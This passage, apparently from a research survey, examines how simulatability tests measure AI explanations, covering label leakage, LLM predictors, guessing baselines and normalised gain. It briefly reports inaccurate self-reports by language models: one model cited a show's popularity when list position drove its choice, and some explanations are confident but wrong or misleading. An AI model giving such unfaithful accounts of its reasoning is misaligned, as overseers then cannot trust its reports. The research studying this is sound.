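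Finally, an explanation that leaks the label can still be a good one. "A girl is not a boy" explains why a sentence about a girl contradicts one about a boy, and it also makes the label easy to guess. For this reason, Hase and colleagues' score keeps leaking explanations and only limits their weight. But the score can't separate good leaking explanations from empty ones, because a bare restatement of the label can earn the whole gain in the leaking group, just as a good reason can. In a test by Sia and colleagues, explanations that a model wrote from the label alone had a higher adjusted score (0.068) than those it wrote from the label and both sentences (0.047).

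### Measures that discount a restated label

When predictions are scored against the correct answer instead of the target model's output, an explanation that repeats the model's wrong answer tends to lower the score. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) scored predictions this way because the experiment added noise that often made the model's own outputs impossible to predict. Its score is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it, with no adjustment for leakage.

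On this measure, *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that two sets of generated explanations lowered accuracy from 57.0% to about 44%, and suggested the leakage-adjusted score might be better. But a score against correct answers measures whether an explanation helps someone solve the task, not whether they can predict the model's output.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with an empty one that only restates the question and answer. If the question is where to keep personal mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluation model gets only this sentence, and another also gets the real explanation. The score is the logarithm of the probability the second model gives the label, minus the logarithm of the probability the first model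 gives it. If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to another label scores below zero.

This works less well when every question has the same labels, such as "true" and "false". The evaluation model can then often read the label off the empty explanation, which leaves almost nothing for a real explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, therefore try to make the evaluation model ignore the leaking words. They do this in three steps:

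- They train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone and find the words it relies on. A small model is likely to pick up shortcuts and not reasoning.
- They have another model fill in those words again as if each possible label were the right one. This gives several versions of the data in which the words no longer reliably indicate the true label.
- They train the evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards clues that work in every one. The score is the average gain in log-probability over a model that sees only the question.

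They tested the measures on explanations whose quality they had fixed in advance. One question asks, in effect, whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation gives facts, such as that horses are bigger than people. The researchers also tested the same facts with "The answer is True" added, a single sentence restating the question and answer, and "The answer is True" alone. A good measure should score the two explanations with facts about equally, and higher than the other two. The table shows the results for these true-or-false questions and for a set of multiple-choice questions. Scores are comparable only within a column.

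| Explanation | True/false: LAS | True/false: REV | True/false: RORA | Multiple choice: LAS | Multiple choice: REV | Multiple choice: RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human explanation and the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
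| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

The adjusted score (LAS) was undefined for two of the true-or-false rows because every explanation in them leaked the answer. On the multiple-choice questions, LAS was highest for the bare answer. REV ranked the explanations correctly on the multiple-choice questions, but on the true-or-false questions it scored the bare answer highest and the human facts lowest. Only RORA passed the test on both sets.

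Jiang and colleagues also had people rate the explanations that four language models wrote for 229 true-or-false questions, by whether they supported the answer and how much new information they added. RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, but 0.36 is still too low for judging single explanations. The result also depends on the settings. If the penalty is too strong, the evaluation model stops using useful clues too, and all the scores fall towards zero. RORA does not check whether an explanation is true.

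Not everyone thinks a restated label should score badly. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that if a measure is meant to show how consistent an explanation is with the output, the output itself should get the highest score. They argue that predictors with a lot of world knowledge obscure this consistency, because they can often answer without the explanation.

To test the idea on people, Chan and colleagues asked five annotators to predict a model's answers to 50 questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Seeing the model's answer as the explanation raised the annotators' accuracy by 51.6 points in plain English and by 71.6 points in the cipher. The cipher made the questions hard for the annotators to solve themselves, which presumably explains the larger gain. A cipher is therefore a neat way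 to make it less useful to guess that the model's answer matches one's own. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is limited as a measure of explanations, because an explanation that only states the model's answer gets the top score while revealing almost nothing about the model's reasoning.

Another approach is to test the explanation on a new input. Sia and colleagues use the explanation to rewrite one of the input sentences, then run the target model again. If the model judged that "The dog is barking at the girl" follows from a scene and explained that "The dog is an animal", it should also judge that "The animal is barking at the girl" follows. No predictor sees the explanation, so the explanation can't give the answer away. But the method covers only this kind of sentence task, and it works badly when the explanation is poor or the automatic rewriting goes wrong.

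Counterfactual simulation, which Mayne and colleagues used in 2026, applies the same idea to a predictor. The predictor has already seen the model's first answer, so an explanation that only restates that answer gives it no new information.

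## Using a language model in place of human participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model make the predictions, a method they call automated simulatability. They give the model a prompt containing the instructions, the examples and any explanations, and it predicts the tested AI's output for each new item. Mayne and colleagues used this method, as did Hong and Roth in their larger tests.

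Replacing human participants with a language model saves a lot of money. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 20,000 tests of 20 predictions each with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for about $7. That is more than 100 times as many predictions as Hase and Bansal collected in person. A language model also starts each test with no memory of the last one, so the same model can be tested with and without explanations and not benefit from practice.

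The drawback is that a language model can often classify the items almost as well as the target model, so it can always guess that the target will answer as it would.

### ConSim's three phases

ConSim is a procedure for comparing concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal calculations through groups of related words. For a classifier that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, one concept might be "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel". The explanation shows how strongly each concept counts for or against each occupation. The test has three phases:

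1. In the initial phase, the predictor reads a description of the task and the list of possible outputs. In some conditions, it also sees which concepts matter most for each output.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 items with the target model's outputs. In some conditions, it also sees which concepts affected each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs on 20 new items. It gets no explanations of these items, because they could leak the answers.

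The target model is right on 20 of the 40 items and wrong on the other 20, but the researchers split the items between the last two phases at random. An evaluation set of 20 items can easily contain 12 errors, and always guessing that the model is right would then score 40%. Evaluation sets are balanced only on average, so the test needs many repetitions with different items.

When the prompts used the real class names, Poché and Jacovi's team found no difference between scores with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. The wording may have encouraged this, since their sample prompt begins "You are a classifier" and asks for the class of each text, without mentioning another model.

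### Evidence that predictors give their own answers

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues tested this suspicion using four openly available language models as predictors: Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. The texts were biographies, news articles, two sets of film reviews and two sets of short messages labelled by emotion. For the biographies and one of the emotion sets, they used groups of three labels that the target model often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. They drew the items 50 times and pooled the results in groups of five, so each score covered 100 predictions.

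The simplest prompt contained only the task description and the class names. Predictors given this prompt had seen none of the target model's outputs and could do little except classify the text themselves, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always naming the true label would score 0.5, because the target model got half of the items wrong. To score above 0.7, a predictor that matched every correct output would also have to match more than 40% of the errors, and one that matched 90% of the correct outputs would have to match more than half of the errors.

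Shared errors and wrong "true" labels could both explain this when the choice is between physician and surgeon. The 0.7 therefore measures how much two classifiers resemble each other, and a predictor with explanations has to beat 0.7 before we can conclude that the explanations help.

A set of IMDB film reviews shows how the own-answer guess performs without this help. Given only the class names, all four predictors named the true label more than 90% of the time, but they matched the target model's outputs only about half the time because they seldom shared its mistakes. The balancing worked as intended, but the predictors kept naming the true label even after seeing the target model's outputs and explanations, and their scores did not improve.

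Poché and colleagues then tested three kinds of explanation: concepts, word weights from LIME, and written rationales from a small language model. They compared each prompt that included explanations with a matching prompt that had none. One concept prompt gave concepts for each class, a second added examples, and a third also gave concepts for each example. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

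| Predictor | Concepts (three versions) | Word weights | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher in all three | Higher | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher in two | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower in two | Lower | Lower |

For the first three predictors, concepts generally added only one to three points, and the gains varied a lot between datasets. These predictors' average scores were between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt. Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse with explanations because it was the weakest of the four.

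Most individual predictions also stayed the same when the prompt changed. On average, two prompts led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of items, even when one contained only the class names.

The quality of the concepts also made little difference. One method described the class "dentist" with the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as evidence against that class. Another used "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", marked as evidence for it. On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, Qwen averaged 0.712 with each method.

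Explanations helped most on the emotion labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The predictors' own answers were less useful there, so they could learn more from the prompt.

Poché and colleagues also tried explicitly telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree". This generally lowered scores, possibly because a predictor that doesn't know where the classifier goes wrong will disagree with it on the wrong inputs.

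The explanations may have led to these results by giving the predictors little new information, or the predictors may have neglected useful information because classifying the text was easier. Poché and colleagues think a shared fault in the test is more plausible than three kinds of explanation failing separately, but they say their results do not prove that the predictors ignored the explanations.

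### Replacing the class names with codes

ConSim addresses this by replacing the class names with neutral codes, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". A predictor may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to work out which code to give from the examples and explanations. In the 2025 experiments, explanations clearly raised scores once the labels were codes.

The 2026 study by Poché and colleagues shows that replacing class names with codes can reward an explanation for the wrong reason. The study added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which the only "concept" for each class is the name of the class. The explanation for Class_0 is then "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. When the real class names were visible, this baseline scored within 0.002 of no explanation. When the labels were codes, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation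 and 0.022 higher than the best of the six real concept methods. The study did not test word weights or written rationales with codes.

The baseline works because it gives the predictor a key to the codes, so the predictor can go back to giving its own answer. With three equally common codes, random guessing scores about 33%. On a balanced set, a predictor that always names the true label scores 50%, so the key adds about 17 points even if the predictor shares none of the target model's errors. With two labels, guessing and naming the true label both score 50%, so the key adds nothing unless there are shared errors.

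The examples in the learning phase are a poor substitute for the key, because half of them have the wrong output. In a balanced set of film reviews, favourable reviews get each code equally often, so the examples can't show which code means "positive".

Here, the explanation reveals what the codes mean, even though the predictor sees no explanations of the test items. Hase and colleagues' adjusted score is meant to detect a different kind of leakage, where the explanation reveals the output on one item. Real explanations can also reveal the codes' meanings. Deleting the class names from them would not solve the problem, because "dentistry" and "teeth" identify a class almost as clearly as "dentist" does. The ranking of the real methods may therefore partly reflect how plainly each one's explanations point to the class names.

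Giving every predictor the key would make the comparison fairer, but that would amount to restoring the class names, so the predictors could again classify the texts themselves. The practical solution is to report the classes-as-concepts score and credit only explanations that score higher.

### Recommendations and limits

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use language models as predictors should:

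- include many of the target model's errors
- include a baseline that leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts
- use several predictors, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows

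ConSim ranks methods by how often each one beats the others, so its rankings don't distinguish a tiny lead from a large one. LIME came first among ten methods of weighting words, but its average lead over the others was only 0.001 to 0.004, and no difference between any two methods was significant.

Scores also depend on prompt layout. Poché and colleagues rearranged ConSim's prompt and asked for one prediction at a time, which raised Qwen's scores on eight of ten kinds of prompt. Explanations can therefore be compared fairly only if the rest of the prompt is the same.

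The 2026 predictors had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and answered without reasoning step by step. The datasets were well known, and the predictors had probably seen them in training. Larger models may behave differently. They may follow an instruction to imitate another model better, but they also classify texts better, so their own answers will be right more often.

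### Other ways to discourage the own-answer guess

One alternative is to ask questions that have no correct answer. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) did this in *ALMANACS*, using yes/no questions about unusual situations on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring and the behaviour of advanced AI. They wanted to avoid rewarding explanations that only teach the subject, as a calculus lesson would.

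Each question comes from a template with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so the predictor can't rely entirely on similar questions it has already seen. The researchers also kept the templates where generalising from one question to another was hardest.

The predictor was GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions with the target model's answers, and in some conditions it also received explanations of those answers. It estimated the probability that the target model would answer "yes". The table shows the average error for two small target models, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exact.

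| Prediction method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression (a simple statistical model) | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, similar questions with different answers | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, the target model's written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
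| GPT-4, attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 did not consistently do better with any of the explanations than without them, and without them it was only 0.01 better than logistic regression. The written reasons look worse for Vicuna mainly because of one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27.

Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use a good explanation, and its predictions improved when they gave it explanations they knew to be true. A check like this makes a null result more informative because it rules out the possibility that the predictor never uses explanations.

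But removing the correct answer doesn't stop predictors from using their own opinions. In He and colleagues' study of economic choices, people's predictions followed their own preferences, and a language model could do the same with moral dilemmas. Having GPT-4 answer the questions itself, and using its answers as the predictions, would show how accurate this strategy is.

Another defence is to warn the predictor. Hase and Potts told their predictors that the target model's accuracy was "imperfect" and that predicting the correct answer would not work, even on questions that looked simple. They gave this warning to every predictor, so their scores don't show whether it helped. Poché and colleagues' instruction to imitate the classifier lowered scores, so a warning like this needs to be tested by comparing scores with and without it.

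Hase and Potts used a more useful baseline. They compared a predictor that saw the target model's first answer and its reasoning with one that saw only the answer. They then trained the target model to give reasoning that made its answers easier to predict. On two of four datasets with model-written follow-up questions, the advantage from seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two, the answer-only predictor also improved, because the target model's answers had become more consistent. Without this baseline, a researcher would have credited that gain to the reasoning.

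Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, avoid prior knowledge by training a new predictor for each test. Their method, SimEvals, trains a machine-learning model to predict the target model's outputs from the information a participant would see. The trained model's accuracy on new items shows how much that information reveals about the outputs. A researcher can train one model on the inputs alone and another on the inputs and explanations, and attribute the difference in accuracy to the explanations.

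A newly trained model has no prior knowledge of film reviews, but it can learn base rates and any other pattern that predicts the output. For a counterfactual task, Chen and colleagues therefore drew each training example from a different target model, so that the predictor couldn't memorise how any one model behaved and had to learn a general way of interpreting the explanations.

SimEvals does not remove leakage. In the forward-simulation version, the predictor sees an explanation of the same item whose output it must predict, so it can learn to read the answer from LIME's word weights. Chen and colleagues also warn against using the predictor's accuracy to forecast how people will score. A trained model may find a pattern that no participant would notice.

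### Explanations of behaviour in real conversations

Most of these tests use short classification tasks or invented questions. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of a language model's unexpected behaviour in real conversations with users. They asked the model why it had responded as it did, then gave a predictor this explanation and the transcript, and had it predict the effects of prompt edits.

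Karvonen and colleagues compared predictors given a target model's explanations with the same predictors reading the transcript alone. They used five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two target models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Explanations from the untrained target models did not improve any predictor's results.

Reading the transcript was a strong baseline. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, meaning it would rate an edit that mattered as more likely to matter than one that did not about 81% of the time. It could not just give its own answer to the user's question in this test, but it could draw on its general knowledge of language models.

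Models' explanations of their choices can also be wrong. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A predictor relying on the stated reason would have expected no change.

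Karvonen and colleagues then trained the target models to explain their behaviour, using the results of earlier experiments. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but lowered the scores of the strongest, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. With only one predictor, the researchers could have concluded either that the training worked or that it did harm, depending on which one they used. Mayne and colleagues found gains, but their target models explained judgements about short records.

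Using the target model as its own predictor does not seem to help either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

### What the results imply for human participants

An explanation that doesn't help a language model may still help people. A model that can already tell surgeons from physicians has little to learn from a list of medical words, but someone unfamiliar with the subject may learn a lot. But in Hong and Roth's yes/no test, explanations helped language models much more than people.

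People can also use the own-answer guess, and a language model is a cheap way to check whether it would work. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can give a language model only the planned items and the class names. If it scores 70% on a balanced two-class set, people who know the subject may also be able to score well above 50% without learning anything about the target model.

This pilot can't replace measuring people's own answers, though. The study of synthetic legal evidence suggests that a language model may share more errors with the target model than people do. If so, its score would overstate the human baseline.

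Items that prevent people from using their own answers may not prevent a language model from doing so. For instance, a model that accepts images might recognise the birds in Kim and colleagues' test, and could then use any clue to which species each option stood for. In contrast, people could use a leaked key to the coded labels on film reviews just as a language model does.

Evidence that language models rank explanations as people would is limited. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4's results broadly agreed with people's, with some exceptions. Chen and colleagues found that large differences between their trained predictors corresponded to similar differences between groups of people. Poché and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no proof that people would rank the methods as their language models did.

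Agreement among the language models doesn't settle this, since they may all be using the same shortcut. In the 2026 experiments, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Language models are therefore best used to choose which explanations and items to test on people.

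## Measuring and reporting the gain over guessing

In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States. He was right in 28 of the 100 forecasts that predicted a tornado and 2,680 of the 2,703 that predicted none, for a total of 2,708 correct out of 2,803, or 96.6% (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always making the majority guess, "no tornado", would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

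Finley's critics soon proposed other scores, and they rated the same forecasts very differently:

- Gilbert ignored the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracted the 1.8 tornadoes that 100 random warnings could be expected to hit. Finley scored 0.216.
- The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51, or 54.9%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm (72 of 2,752, or 2.6%). Finley scored 0.523.
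- The mathematician M. H. Doolittle compared Finley's 96.6% with the 94.7% expected of someone who issued 100 warnings at random. Finley scored 0.355.

Finley shows some skill on all three scores, although always saying "no tornado" would have been right more often. The scores compare him with a forecaster who issues warnings at random, who is easier to beat than one who never issues any. A town that wants warnings might reasonably prefer Finley's forecasts to a rule that misses every tornado. But anyone who cites his 96.6% accuracy as evidence of skill has to answer Gilbert's objection.

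Doolittle had little faith in the 0.355 figure. Finley's percentage mixes easy and hard predictions, and Doolittle wrote that subtracting chance from it "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

### One formula, several baselines

If a participant scores *s* and a baseline scores *b* on the same items, the plain difference is *s* − *b*. It is easy to understand, and researchers often use it to compare explanations.

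*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to imitate the target model with the help of explanations and another without them, and reports the difference between their scores. The imitators also see explanations of the test items, so either leakage or insight could raise the difference.

The drawback of the plain difference is that the room for improvement varies. Going from 50% to 56% makes up 12% of the possible improvement, while going from 90% to 96% makes up 60% of it. The normalised gain takes this into account by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

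normalised gain = (s − b) / (1 − b)

It is 100% for a perfect score, zero for a score equal to the baseline and negative for anything lower.

In the example of 200 film reviews, suppose a participant who has practised with the classifier matches 168 of its labels, or 84%. The table compares this score with four of the guessing strategies.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Plain difference | Normalised gain |
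|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | +34 points | 68% |
| Majority guess | 71% | +13 points | 45% |
| Own-answer guess, 90% accurate | 78% | +6 points | 27% |
| Assume-correct guess, every true label known | 85% | −1 point | −7% |

A researcher could truthfully report any of these four gains, so a normalised gain means little unless the baseline is named next to it.

Cohen's kappa has the same form. The baseline is the agreement to be expected if the participant and the model gave their labels independently, each at their usual rates. If the participant predicts "positive" on a share *p* of the items and the model outputs it on a share *q*, then

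b = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doolittle scored Finley's forecasts with the same calculation. A forecast-checking guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, lists it under two modern names, the Heidke skill score and Cohen's kappa.

Balanced accuracy is another way to correct for one label being more common than the other. It is the average of the participant's accuracy on items the model labelled "positive" and on items it labelled "negative". *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which 1% of cases are positive. Always predicting "negative" then gives 99% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. With two labels, Peirce's score is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

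### What kappa and balanced accuracy miss

Kappa corrects only for how often the participant and the model use each label. The reader who judges 90% of the reviews correctly and gives those judgements as predictions calls 132 of the 200 reviews positive, and the classifier calls 142 positive. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.66 × 0.71 + 0.34 × 0.29, or 56.7% of reviews. They actually agree on 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.567), or 0.49.

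Many researchers would call that moderate agreement, but the reader knows nothing about the classifier. The two agree because both are usually right about whether a critic liked a film.

The next table gives several scores for the strategies described earlier. The last column is the unweighted average of the scores on true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Average of the four groups |
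|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 71% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Own-answer guess, 90% accurate | 78% | 76% | 0.49 | 50% |
| Assume-correct guess | 85% | 82% | 0.64 | 50% |
| Apparent-answer guess | 85.5% | 85% | 0.66 | 75% |
| Participant with some insight | 78% | 77% | 0.51 | 74% |

Balanced accuracy and kappa expose the majority guess, but they barely separate the own-answer guesser from a participant with some insight. The average of the four groups separates them clearly. It corrects for an unbalanced item set during scoring, so it is useful when the researcher has already collected predictions on one. Neither this average nor a balanced set exposes the apparent-answer guess.

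The average of four groups is also noisy. Each of the 14 false negatives moves it by 1.8 points, compared with 0.2 for each of the 126 true positives. A participant who gets three more false negatives right by luck gains more than five points.

Kappa can also mislead when some labels are much more common than others. Delgado and Tibau (2019) show in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* that, in some such cases, the worse of two classifiers gets the higher kappa. For a prediction test, it is usually clearer to calculate the score of each guessing strategy and report the gain over it.

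When the baseline is close to 100%, dividing by the small remainder magnifies every error in a normalised gain. A participant who scores 94% against a baseline of 95% has a normalised gain of −20%, despite losing only one point. Averaging normalised gains can therefore be misleading. Suppose that explanations raise the score from 50% to 60% on one dataset (a normalised gain of 20%) and lower it from 95% to 94% on another (−20%). The average normalised gain is zero, even though the average score has risen from 72.5% to 77%, a normalised gain of 16%. Averaging the scores before normalising is safer.

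### Explanations from 18 language models

Mayne and colleagues used normalised gain to measure how much language models' explanations help predict the models' answers. Their baseline is the predictor's accuracy when it sees the original question, the target model's answer and the altered question, but no explanation. They took 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from each of seven datasets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Eighteen target models answered the 7,000 pairs, and five language models predicted their answers.

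Explanations raised accuracy for every target model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points when averaged over the predictors. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives five of the 18 results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Target model | Without explanation | With explanation | Plain difference | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73% | 69.51% | 3.78 | 11.0% (9.1 to 13.0) |
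| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37% | 81.19% | 10.82 | 36.5% (34.3 to 39.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.98% | 79.49% | 7.51 | 26.8% (24.3 to 29.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 | 28.4% (25.6 to 30.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 9.55 | 34.7% (32.3 to 37.2) |

For the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, the normalised gain is (69.51 − 65.73) / (100 − 65.73) = 3.78 / 34.27, or 11.0%. Normalising can also change how models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a slightly larger plain difference than Claude Opus 4.5 but a smaller normalised gain, because its baseline was lower. The intervals overlap, so neither ranking is certain.

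Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain of all. The companies' flagship models showed no clear trend.

Mayne and colleagues write that the best explanations fix about a third of wrong predictions. This is a net figure, so an explanation that corrects 40 of 100 wrong predictions but makes seven correct ones wrong has a normalised gain of 33%.

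The averages also hide failures. The normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so someone who relied on its explanations would have predicted its answers less accurately than someone who ignored them.

The gain also depends on the predictor. Normalised gains calculated from the predictors' average accuracies were about 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors and about 23% to 24% for the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The stronger predictors could work out more without help, and normalising did not remove this difference. The five predictors still ranked the target models in a fairly similar order, with an agreement index of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

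No explanation could have brought the score to 100%, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen 3 32B, the highest possible normalised gain was 77.8%, and its explanations achieved 35.6%.

### How the baseline changed the ranking

Mayne and colleagues also tried a weaker baseline on the Qwen 3 family, in which the predictor saw only the altered question. The gain over this baseline included everything the predictor learned from the original question, the answer and the explanation. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest gain of the 18 models in the main test, had the highest gain in its family with this baseline.

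The model's explanations had not improved. It gives nearly the same answer to every case in a dataset, and the predictors would have answered differently. They therefore predicted it badly before seeing any of its answers, and seeing a single answer helped them a lot. Measuring the gain against the weaker baseline, in which predictors see no answers, attributes to the explanation what the answer alone reveals.

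The copy guess is a stronger baseline. It would have been right nearly every time for this model, so the gain over it would be strongly negative.

A third kind of baseline tests whether an explanation contains information specific to the model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Family of the target model | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
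|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped predictors more than outsiders' explanations did in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the difference was statistically significant each time. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders can't see. But outsiders' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from any capable model's account of the case and the answer. Part of it may have been just a reason to stop expecting a change, since the predictors often expected one when they had no explanations.

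The same study reports that 5% to 15% of explanations are "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. This measure has no baseline, so it may include cases where all five were also wrong without the explanation, which therefore misled nobody. Counting only cases where at least one predictor was right before reading the explanation would be fairer.

### Scores without a comparison

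*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which introduced model-written follow-up questions, reports a score called simulation precision. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model will answer the follow-ups. Precision is the share of follow-ups on which the person's inference matches the model's answer, excluding those that the explanation does not settle.

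On yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. In a second task, the model chose the better of two replies to a post, and precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. The study concludes that the explanations are not precise enough, because people often infer the wrong answer from them.

We can't tell whether these scores are too low or too high, because nobody made the predictions without an explanation. People could have inferred many of the answers from the model's first answer or from their own knowledge, which the instructions allowed them to use where the explanation didn't address the question. Hong and Roth included a condition without explanations, so their readers can see how much the explanations added to people's accuracy.

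On the second task, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. GPT-4 was also the target model for half of those results, so it would usually have been right if it had given its own preference. This may partly explain why the study's highest precision, 93.0%, came from GPT-4 predicting its own outputs.

The study does include one control. The researchers made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that people paid attention to the explanations and that the score can distinguish a very bad explanation from an ordinary one, but not that an ordinary explanation is better than none. The scores also cover only the follow-ups that the explanation settled, which were 59% of those written for the yes/no questions. An explanation that settles few follow-ups can have high precision and still be of little help.

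### Which baseline fits which claim

Meteorologists' general rule, given in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992), is to use the most accurate naive method as the baseline. Climatology means forecasting from the long-run average, like the majority guess, and persistence means forecasting no change, like the copy guess. The best mixture of the two is more accurate than either alone, so measuring against it gives the forecaster a lower skill score. CAWCR likewise advises that random chance is usually not the best comparison.

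For prediction tests, this rule needs an addition, because the most accurate guess may require knowledge that the participant doesn't have. The assume-correct guess scores 85% on the film reviews only for someone who judges every review correctly. A participant who judges 90% of them correctly would score 78% by giving their own answers. If they score 84%, they have probably learned something about the classifier, even though a perfect reader who knew nothing about it would score 85%.

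| Claim | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| Users should act on their own predictions instead of trusting the model every time | Assume-correct guess, at the model's natural accuracy |
| The participant has learned something about this model | The participant's own answers to the items |
| The participant has learned more than how often each output occurs | The best constant answer for each recognisable group of items |
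| The participant can foresee the effect of an edit | The better of copying the first answer and always predicting a change |
| The explanation helps people predict | The same test without the explanation |
| The explanation reveals something specific to this model | An explanation of the same answer from another model |

When several rows apply, it makes sense to report the gain over each. A researcher who tries many guessing rules and keeps the best one should choose it on separate items, because a rule may fit the test items by luck and make the baseline too high.

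There is a good case that knowing the base rates counts as understanding, contrary to the assumption behind the third row, because a model's usual answers are facts about the model too. The weather forecaster H. H. Clayton objected to Gilbert's score in 1889 on similar grounds. Gilbert calculated chance from how often each kind of weather occurred during the test itself, and Clayton thought it should come from past records. Murphy agrees that Gilbert's method underestimates skill, since it gives no credit to a forecaster who recognises that a season will be unusual.

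The researcher works out the majority guess from the model's test outputs, which no participant has seen. Subtracting that guess's accuracy from participants' scores therefore also takes away credit for finding out which output is most common.

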